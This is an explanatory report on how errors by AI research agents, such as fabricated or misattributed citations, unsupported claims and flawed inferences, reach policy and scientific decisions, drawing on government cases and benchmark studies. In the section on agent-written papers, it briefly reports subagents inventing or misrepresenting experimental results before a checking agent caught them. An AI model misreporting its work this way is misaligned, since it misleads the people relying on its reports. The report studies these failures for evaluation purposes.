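# How errors by AI agents pass into regulatory, policy and scientific decisions

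## What AI agents produce and how it becomes part of a decision

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, files and program code. Officials, consultants and scientists use agents and simpler chatbots to find and summarise evidence, and to draft documents that governments and scientific bodies use to make decisions. Both make mistakes, and some of these remain in the finished documents. For example, South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, 17 days after publishing it, because the draft cited research that did not exist (Bhattacharya, *Five Times AI Hallucinations Embarrassed Governments*, 2026).

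### Chatbots and agents

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text. Given a request, it assembles sequences of words that are statistically likely to follow, as Hines, Bian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating environmental health sciences through data and metadata standards*. The simplest chatbots do only this. If someone asks one for three studies on river pollution, it produces three titles with authors and journals from patterns it learned in training. Some of the studies may exist, but the chatbot doesn't look anything up, so there is no source behind the answer to compare it with.

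An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a program that observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool, updates its memory, checks the outcome and repeats. Researchers have not agreed on what separates a chatbot from an agent. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some use "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of the steps. The narrower sense, with tools and many steps, fits the systems that people use to review evidence.

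A deep research agent searches for sources and writes a report with citations. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce it to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets. A fetch returns the full content of one page. The agent alternates between the two, building up a pool of documents, until it stops. The model then writes a report from the user's question and the pool. Yu and colleagues want the report to stick to what is in the pool, deal with sources that disagree, and answer the question.

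The formula omits the knowledge that the model *f* absorbed in training, although their list of errors accounts for it. When the pool lacks what the report needs, the model may fill the gap from that knowledge, and the resulting sentence reads just like the sentences around it.

OpenAI released deep research, a well-known agent of this type, in February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a tool that works unattended for 5 to 30 minutes, draws on hundreds of online sources and is intended for people in finance, science, policy and engineering. It can also read files the user supplies and run Python code to analyse data, according to the *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI promised clear citations that would make the output easy to verify. It also warned, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives ChatGPT new web research skills* (2025), that the agent could invent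 facts, draw wrong inferences, confuse rumour with fact and convey uncertainty badly.

Those warnings concern an early product, and the software has improved since. Access to search helps. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which alternating between reasoning and tool use cut one measure of invented content from 14% to 6%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts that covers evidence up to December 2025, concludes that made-up content has generally become less common but that systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks. Reviews of scientific evidence are usually complex, so they remain open to such mistakes.

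### Three kinds of error

To illustrate the differences, suppose an environment ministry plans to set a minimum width for grass strips beside streams and wants to know whether the strips keep fertiliser out of the water. It asks an agent for an evidence synthesis, which is a systematic collection and summary of the studies on a question.

A factual error is a false statement about the world or about the contents of a source. For example, an agent writes that a field trial tested strips 5 metres wide when the strips were 15 metres wide.

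A citation error is a fault in the link between a statement and its source. An agent might support a sentence about clay soils by citing a 2019 article that does not exist, in a real hydrology journal (a fabricated citation). It might cite a real article but give the wrong journal and year (a misattributed citation). Or it might correctly cite a real article for a statement about nitrate when the article reports only phosphorus measurements. The statement about nitrate is then an unsupported claim, though it could still be true.

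A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion, classification or calculation based on inputs that may all be correct. For example, the agent finds that nitrate in one stream fell from 40 to 30 milligrams per litre after farmers planted strips, and it reports a fall of one third. The actual fall is one quarter (10 out of 40). The measurements and the reference are correct, so a reviewer who only checks the measurements against the source will miss the error.

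The categories overlap. If the agent cites the field trial for its 5-metre figure, the sentence is both a factual error and an unsupported claim. Separating the categories is still useful because different checks catch different errors. A search of the journal's index exposes the invented article, but somebody has to read the phosphorus paper to see that it has nothing on nitrate, and redo the division to find the missing quarter.

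The popular word "hallucination" covers different kinds of error. Hines and colleagues use it for falsehoods that a model states with strong certainty, including both false facts and invented references. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists basic reasoning failures separately. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also distinguishes between citing a source that does not exist and citing one that does not support the claim.

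*DeepFact* (2026), a study of how to check such reports, gives a real example of a misclassification that passed a check. A sentence in a research report listed several collections of test questions as "multi-hop", meaning that each answer requires linking several facts, and included one called Natural Questions. An automated checker marked the sentence as supported because the cited paper did use Natural Questions. A human expert marked it as wrong because researchers generally treat that collection as single-step.

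### Five stages from output to decision

An error in an agent's output can harm a public decision only if people use that output in making it. The table divides the path from output to decision into five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who could stop the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Generation | The agent writes a false statement, a bad reference or a faulty conclusion | The agent's developer; the person who sets the task and chooses the permitted sources |
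| 2. Drafting | A person puts the output into a draft | The drafter, by opening the sources and redoing the calculations |
| 3. Review | A manager, client, colleague or peer reviewer passes the draft | That reviewer |
| 4. Adoption | A public or scientific body issues the document or bases a decision on it | The officials who sign it; outsiders, if the body publishes a draft for comment |
| 5. Reuse | Other people cite the document, or other agents retrieve it | Readers who trace a claim to its origin; the publisher, by correcting or withdrawing the document; in some cases a court |

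Producing a report often involves more than one agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which one agent condenses the pages a search engine returns, another writes notes with citations from the condensed text, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report from the notes. The paper compares this to a game of telephone, because both the content and the citations can change at each handover. People see little of this process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the general concern that agents leave humans fewer chances to intervene before a failure causes harm. When agents write a report, the drafter is usually the first person with a real chance to intervene.

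The drafter is also the best placed person on the list, because he or she knows which paragraphs came from an agent and still has the agent's links. Once the text is in a draft, the invented article on clay soils is one footnote among many, and the reviewer may not know that an agent was involved. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, argues that governments built their civil services, research centres and layers of review on the assumption that humans produce the knowledge that passes through them. A reviewer who shares that assumption will take for granted that the author has at least seen the works in the footnotes, and will spend the available time on the argument.

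In the South African case, outsiders stopped the error at the fourth stage, before final adoption. The government had opened the draft for public comment. The news outlet News24 then found the false references, and the journals' editors confirmed that the articles did not exist, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy Because The Research In It Was Fake*. This safeguard works only if the body publishes a draft and someone outside it checks the draft.

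Reuse is harder to observe. In May 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found invented data and a non-existent source in a report by the accounting firm EY. GPTZero's researchers warned that such a report can "poison the well" for later researchers, especially when a well-known firm hosts it, as The Indian Express reported in *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem, and its warning does not include a measure of how often this happens. The warning is still plausible, because removing the report from EY's website does not correct any work that had already copied from it.

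### Why a false footnote matters more in a public decision

A public body that restricts what people may do, or spends public money, usually has to give reasons and show evidence for them. In the United States, the documents and evidence on which an agency based a decision form the administrative record. If someone challenges the decision, the court generally judges it on that record and does not gather new evidence. The court can set aside a decision that lacks a reasoned basis under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard. Other countries have different rules, though many also expect written reasons.

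Suppose the imaginary ministry requires 15-metre strips on all soils, and a farmer on clay land goes to court. If the invented 2019 article was the only support for including clay, the ministry has no evidence for that part of its rule, even if the rest of the review is sound. In a magazine essay, the same footnote would embarrass the author but would not impose a rule on anyone. The issue has already come up in a US court. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis on a little-known journalism site, a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, which appeared where the law required evidence.

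Scientific bodies also depend on written evidence, even when a court is unlikely to read it. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) uses a documented assessment to assign a species its Red List category, which indicates its risk of extinction. Others then use that category in their planning.

A false footnote does not always undermine a decision, because the conclusion may also rest on ten sound studies. According to *When AI «hallucinates»* (2025), from ETSII UPM, an engineering school in Madrid, the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct reports for the Australian government and for a Canadian province, and in both cases the official position was that the errors did not affect the substance or conclusions. That may be right, but outsiders can check it only if the report has good provenance, meaning a record of which source, passage or data each statement came from. Otherwise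 they have to trust the organisation that made the mistake.

### Admitted and inferred AI use

Official documents seldom state whether a language model helped to produce them. Undisclosed use is hard to count, because a document without such a statement may have been written with or without one. Investigators therefore often have to infer AI use after the fact, and some of these inferences are much stronger than others.

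An admission is the best evidence that AI contributed to an error. According to the news site iAfrica, Deloitte told Australia's finance department in September 2025 that its use of generative AI tools had led to errors in footnotes and references. Admissions can be partial. Deloitte's Canadian firm said that AI had not written its report and had only supported a limited number of citations. Accounts of an admission can also differ. iAfrica writes that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted to AI-invented sources in two of its reports, whereas George writes only that outside researchers found references that were "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous".

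A document can also contain traces of AI use. In May 2025 the Washington Post found the string "oaicite" in web addresses in the footnotes of a White House report on children's health. Many people regard the string as a mark of ChatGPT. The White House press secretary attributed the report's errors to "formatting issues". The string is good evidence that somebody obtained those references through an OpenAI product, but it does not show that the product wrote the surrounding argument or supplied the false references that lack the string.

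The type of error alone is weaker evidence that AI was used. Citations of nonexistent articles in real journals are typical of language models, but people also garble references, copy them from one another without reading them, and occasionally make them up. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" for the false references in his department's draft. He is probably right, but his explanation is still an inference, even though he was the minister responsible for the document.

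Statistical methods can estimate how much of a literature language models have processed. George cites a 2025 analysis of shifts in word use across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Such an estimate cannot be used to identify particular abstracts or to judge whether they are accurate. Detection software tries to judge individual documents, but George describes the current tools as imperfect.

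Disclosure rules could reduce guesswork about the use of AI. iAfrica reports that after the Deloitte affair, the Canadian government began requiring contract bidders to declare all intended uses of AI.

Even a full admission usually leaves it unclear whether the tool was a chatbot answering from memory or an agent that had searched for sources. Deloitte's phrase, "generative AI tools", could describe either. The public cases are therefore good evidence of how machine-written errors get through drafting and review, but much poorer evidence of how often agents make them. Measuring the error rate requires tests in which researchers know which system wrote the text and can follow what it did at each step.

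## How agents come to cite sources wrongly

Researchers have tested how accurately dozens of language models cite sources, some with access to search and some without. Models that answer from memory often invent references. Search makes this less common, but models that use it frequently cite real pages for claims those pages don't contain.

### References composed from memory

A model without search writes a reference one fragment at a time, and each fragment affects what is likely to come next. If someone asks for a paper on a topic, the model starts with surnames that often appear in that field. The surnames and the topic make certain title words likely, and the title makes certain journals likely. The model then adds a year, a volume and page numbers to complete the format, without ever checking whether the whole reference matches a real paper.

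Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined a reference that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented when he asked it for papers on a marketing technique called recency–frequency–monetary (RFM) analysis. The model cited a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers, but no such article exists. Niimi traced some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal to separate real publications. The rest of the title and the page numbers were made up.

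How often a paper appeared in the training text largely determines whether a model cites it correctly. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science papers and looked each one up. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. He used citation counts as a rough measure of how often each paper appeared in the training text. The model began to shift from composing references to recalling them at around 90 citations, and it reproduced them almost word for word above roughly 1,250. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than other details. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for less-cited papers and began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. These thresholds are rough because they come from one model, one field and 100 references. But a field trial of grass strips is unlikely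 to collect 1,000 citations, so the model would probably compose, rather than recall, references to much of the literature behind a policy review.

Agents can cite even very famous papers wrongly if the papers resemble each other. GPT-4.1 attached the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to the author list of a paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images. The lead author has two highly cited papers with nearly identical titles, and others have surveyed the subject. Niimi thinks the model blended these works.

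Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without search access to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field the researchers checked.

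The test may be harder than ordinary writing because in 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fake that the same group had found in print, and there may be no obvious real paper to put in its place. However, the models rarely repeated the printed fakes and made up new ones instead.

Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, declined to answer in 52.1% of its responses, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Only one other model declined more than 3% of the time. Niimi, citing earlier research, attributes this to developers' training methods, which tend to reward a confident answer over "I don't know".

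### What search has changed

The early evidence about false references comes mostly from chatbots. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two chatbots could replicate the results of human-conducted systematic reviews. In law, the best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York court sanctioned an attorney for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

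A model with search can copy a real title and address from a search result instead of relying on memory. In many systems, however, the model still writes out the reference itself and can introduce errors. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database does not solve the problem, since the model may corrupt the bibliographic details while processing the results. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a medical tool, returned some fake citations. The paper suggests that OpenEvidence may take its citations from the search features of existing medical collections, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

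Search also creates new ways to cite sources wrongly, such as relying on an abstract without reading the full paper. Suppose the agent in the grass-strip example reads in an abstract that strips reduced nitrate in streams. This happened only on sandy soil, but that detail is in the full paper, which the agent never fetches. The agent then cites the paper, with an accurate reference, for the false claim that strips work on all soils.

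Other errors arise when one agent hands material to another. Hirsch and colleagues traced these errors in three open-source systems: TrajectoryKit, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent. They compared sentences written by each component with the material it had received. They counted invented content and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

In AI-Q, excerpts copied from a single page were wrong 3.8% of the time. Summaries that combined several search results had mistakes in 62.0% of the sampled sentences, and research notes based on the search results had mistakes in 70.8%. The orchestrator's error rate was 30.9%, lower than in the summaries or notes, but 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator because it writes the text that people see.

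In a report on central bank reserves, AI-Q's orchestrator gave average durations of 10 and 27 months for two types of investment. Its notes attributed these figures to one World Bank document, but it cited a different one. The orchestrator can also retrieve a list of the titles and addresses found during the search, so it can cite a page based on its title without having the text. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identification numbers of its own internal notes, which are no use to a reader.

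Agents also draw on what the model learned in training. AI-Q's orchestrator cited a Japanese study of food safety for several points that were not in any of the material it had received. Some of those points were in the study anyway, which suggests that the model already knew something about the subject. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often this happens in chat systems with search. Upwards of 15% to 20% of the claims in their answers matched neither the pages they cited nor the other pages their searches returned. These claims were also less accurate than the rest. Many other claims were based on a page that the system had found but did not cite.

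Hirsch and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the notes. The share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. The standard error on each figure is about 4 points, so some or all of the gain could be due to chance.

### Four forms of citation error

These mechanisms produce four forms of citation error. They appear here from the easiest to detect to the hardest.

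A checker can catch a fabricated citation, such as the RFM article, by searching for its title in bibliographic indexes. Topaz and colleagues searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and reviewed close matches by hand in case a similar title belonged to a different paper. If the search doesn't find the title, that is strong evidence of fabrication but not proof, because the indexes are incomplete.

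The check is much harder for archives, where a document may exist in a single copy and no general index covers it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which keeps heavily used archives on war and humanitarian relief, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two sources that don't exist, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

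The ICRC asks people to use its online catalogue, or published scholarship that cites its archives accurately. It also says that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information. A fabricated reference can therefore cast suspicion on an archive as well as waste its staff's time. The notice overstates the problem by saying that generative AI tools always produce an answer, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time in the biomedical test.

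The notice doesn't include the number of requests. The nearest figure is from the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, though only some of those contain false citations. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library will probably limit the time its staff spend searching for such records.

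A misattributed citation points to a real work but describes it wrongly. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi the correct title of a paper on retrieval-augmented generation, a technique for feeding search results to a model. The paper has more than 12,000 citations and appeared in the proceedings of a 2020 conference, but GPT-4.1 cited it as a 2023 journal article.

Searching for the title will not expose this error, because the title is real. The checker has to open the official record and compare each field with the reference, especially the author list. Topaz and colleagues looked at references that named a real paper and gave at least one working identifier (a code that leads to the paper's record). The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the model kept the right first author and invented the others. The identifier also needs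 checking, because one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics.

Inaccurate citations of real papers may be nearly as common as citations of invented ones. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined 300 references on the intensive care of brain injury and disease, generated by GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Eighty-five of them (28.3%) did not exist, and another 80 contained some other inaccuracy. Quoting the combined error rate of 55.0% as the rate of invented papers would nearly double the true figure.

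A claim is unsupported when its citation correctly identifies a real source, but the source doesn't say what the claim says. AI-Q wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release. The press release confirms the $1 billion but does not contain the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article, neither of which AI-Q cited. A link checker or a title search would pass this citation, and so might a person who opens the press release and stops after finding the $1 billion. To catch the error, a checker has to open the source and find the passage that supports each part of the sentence.

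In the fourth form, the source supports the claim but is unreliable. One example is a retracted paper, which a journal has formally withdrawn, for instance because the data were wrong or invented. Retracted papers often stay online, and an agent can summarise one faithfully and cite it correctly.

Models are poor at recognising retracted papers from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models labelled 82%, 84% and 88% of them as not retracted. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. They very rarely made the opposite mistake, with at most 55 false claims of retraction about 34,070 sound articles.

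The training data help to explain this. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that about a third were in it. The researchers checked 145 of the papers they found, and for 79% of those, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

An agent with search or a human checker could look up whether a paper has been retracted. In the same study, the index OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. The lookup is quick, but someone has to think of doing it. People forget too, and 53% of those papers were cited by at least one later work a year or more after their retraction.

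Accurate citations of unreliable sources are the hardest of these errors to catch, because most unreliable sources carry no warning. Before EY withdrew its report containing invented data, an agent could have quoted the report accurately and linked to it on the firm's website. To catch the error, a checker would have needed to know the subject well enough to ask where EY's numbers came from and judge whether they were credible.

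### Measured rates in deep research agents

Many tests of research agents use the same set of questions, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). It measures citation accuracy using pairs of a statement and the web address cited for it. A report's score is the share of its pairs in which the source supports the statement, or zero if the report has no pairs. The overall accuracy is the average of the report scores. If 9 of 10 pairs are supported in one report and 10 of 100 in another, the accuracy is 50%, although only 19 of the 110 pairs (17%) are supported. Other studies calculate their rates differently, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

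*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* has the best available figures on nonexistent sources. The researchers tested every web address that ten models and agents cited in answer to a set of questions. Software tried to open each address and, if that failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. The researchers counted an address as invented if both attempts failed.

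By this measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent invented 13.3% of the 11,309 addresses it cited, and OpenAI's invented 3.5% of its 4,121. Together, their rate was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models that ran a simpler search. The combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which cited an average of 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so deep research does not always produce more invented addresses.

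The paper's claim that its rates are lower bounds is doubtful, because its method counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive has no copy. An agent can also give a wrong address for a real article. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Unsupported claims are much more common. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions, partly from the same set. Software split the reports into sentences and matched each to its citation. A language model then read the cited page and decided whether it supported the sentence. The team calibrated this automated judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

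The judge accepted 76.8% of the cited claims from Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, and 38.9% from GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of the leading commercial models. Newer releases were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% against 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Working links did not indicate accuracy. Only one of 2,159 checks of GPT-5.4's links failed, yet the judge accepted fewer than half of its cited claims.

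The true rate of unsupported claims may be somewhat lower than these results imply. When uncertain, the judge counted a claim as unsupported, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the agent may not have meant to cite. The paper doesn't give the total number of claims, although it mentions 1,272 for GPT-5 Mini.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times an agent could use its tools, which were mainly for searching and reading pages. The table gives the share of cited claims that the judge accepted.

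| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall between 2 and 150 calls is 42 percentage points, which the paper writes as "42%". The paper attributes the fall to models having more trouble matching facts to sources as the number of sources grows. That fits the errors in AI-Q, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The result is still evidence against assuming that a report is better supported because the agent consulted more pages.

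Hirsch and colleagues tested their three systems on 20 of the shared questions. The citations adequately supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed support in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. These figures count a sentence with no citation as a failure, whereas Onweller and colleagues judged only claims with a citation. When Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q on 50 questions, it scored 64.5% with uncited sentences counted as failures, but 87.6% when only the citations given were judged. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had a more serious problem. It repeatedly attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it.

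## Factual and reasoning errors, and how they accumulate over a long task

An agent can cite the right source but misread it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a long task, it may then build on the mistake. Agents check their own work, but they miss many errors and often fail to fix the ones they find.

### Reading errors and inference errors

A reading error is a factual error about the contents of a source. Suppose the environment ministry's agent reads a field trial in which grass strips reduced the nitrate in streams by 25% in summer. If the agent writes 35%, it has the wrong number. If it writes that strips reduce nitrate by 25% and leaves out the summer, it has dropped a qualification. If it presents the figure as a result for groundwater, it has confused the population studied, streams, with another. A reviewer who opens the paper can see any of these mistakes.

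People make reading errors too. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, estimated that three leading models damaged or lost an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 edits. IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* reported that such models corrupted data about a quarter of the time. The paper's figure is the share of content damaged or lost, not how often the models corrupted data.

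An inference error is a mistake in reasoning, and an agent can make one even when it has read its sources correctly. It might apply the wrong rule, for example by counting every trial when the ministry's guidelines say to count only those that lasted at least two years. The same can happen with the rules for assigning Red List categories. The agent might also mistake a correlation for a cause. Streams beside farms with strips contain less nitrate, and the agent credits the strips, although the farmers who planted them also used less fertiliser. Or it might leave out contrary studies. If five trials found a benefit and three found none, an agent that cites only the five can describe each one accurately and still mislead the ministry.

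Comparing each sentence of a report with its source doesn't reveal inference errors. The five favourable trials all exist and the agent describes their results correctly, so the checker has to look for studies that the report doesn't mention. The fertiliser mistake is even harder to catch, because fertiliser use may not appear anywhere in the report or its sources, and the checker has to know enough about farming to ask about it. Separate models that check reports, covered in a later section, miss the same errors if they only compare sentences with the cited pages.

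### Two research papers written by agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes inference errors in agents' work in detail. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then graded what the agents wrote. Neither paper was public at the time, so the agents could not look up the answers.

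One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The other was how to build an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions less accurate.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for running experiments, full web access and the ability to delegate work to subagents. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

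The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper received a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

The alarm paper contains the clearest inference error. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did no better than methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed, from his own work in the field, that the signals the agent tested don't work. A fact-checker could therefore have reproduced every result and still missed the mistake.

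The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, which beat two published methods on artificially altered data. On real data, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent did not run the published methods on the real data.

David Africa, who graded the personality paper, found that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, and that the results did not extend to a set of ten. He also objected to how the agent measured the traits. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted that trait's typical words in the model's output. This measure could show success even if the model had learned only some vocabulary.

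The agents were much better at reporting their results accurately. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five. The researchers found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result.

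As instructed, both agents sent their drafts to a reviewing subagent and to outside AI review tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and in its final review of the alarm paper it pointed out that negative results from six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also reran experiments and added tests, but neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Both gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

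It is hard to tell how good the AI reviews were. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent found a dataset with real changes, which was better than the mostly artificial data in the main runs. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

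Reviewing evidence for a ministry differs from designing AI experiments, but an agent could make the same bad inference in both. For example, it could correctly report three small studies that found no harm from a pesticide, then conclude that the pesticide is harmless.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose the agent has the same probability *e* of making an error at each step, and an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another. The chance that a run of *n* steps contains no errors is then

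(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of an error-free run is about 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50 steps and 13% for 100. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors without introducing new ones, the effective error rate falls to 1%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps with no errors remaining rises to about 61%.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested whether success declines this way, using 10,664 runs by nine models on tasks of different lengths. It compared three shapes of decline in 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, which the formula produces, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. The formula is therefore a reasonable first approximation of how success falls with length. But an experiment on document editing shows that it is much less reliable for predicting a particular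 agent's performance on a long task from its error rate on a short one.

### What happens to a document over 20 edits

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted to measure how much models damage a document when people ask for one change after another. Normally this would require experts to write out the correct result of every edit. The researchers avoided that by using edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original.

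A pair of edits like this is a round trip. The researchers chained ten round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and ran the test on 19 models. They used 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit began in a new session with only the output of the previous edit, so a model that had lost an entry could not recover it from the original.

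After each round trip, software extracted the document's content, compared it with the original's and gave it a score, with 100% for a perfect match. The software ignored differences that don't affect the meaning. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg didn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered it a lot.

The table shows average scores for five of the models. The last column shows the share of runs with at least one large failure, which Laban and colleagues define as a fall of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

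| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |

Rare, large failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model, although the averages suggest a steady accumulation of small mistakes. A model would reproduce the document almost perfectly in many round trips, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. A person who spot-checks a few edits could easily see only good ones.

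Models also generally did worse on ordinary prose than on code. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Scores were lower on longer documents too. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Removing related but irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

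GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% when it could read and write files and run code, slightly less than without these tools. Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools and warn that a better agent system might score higher.

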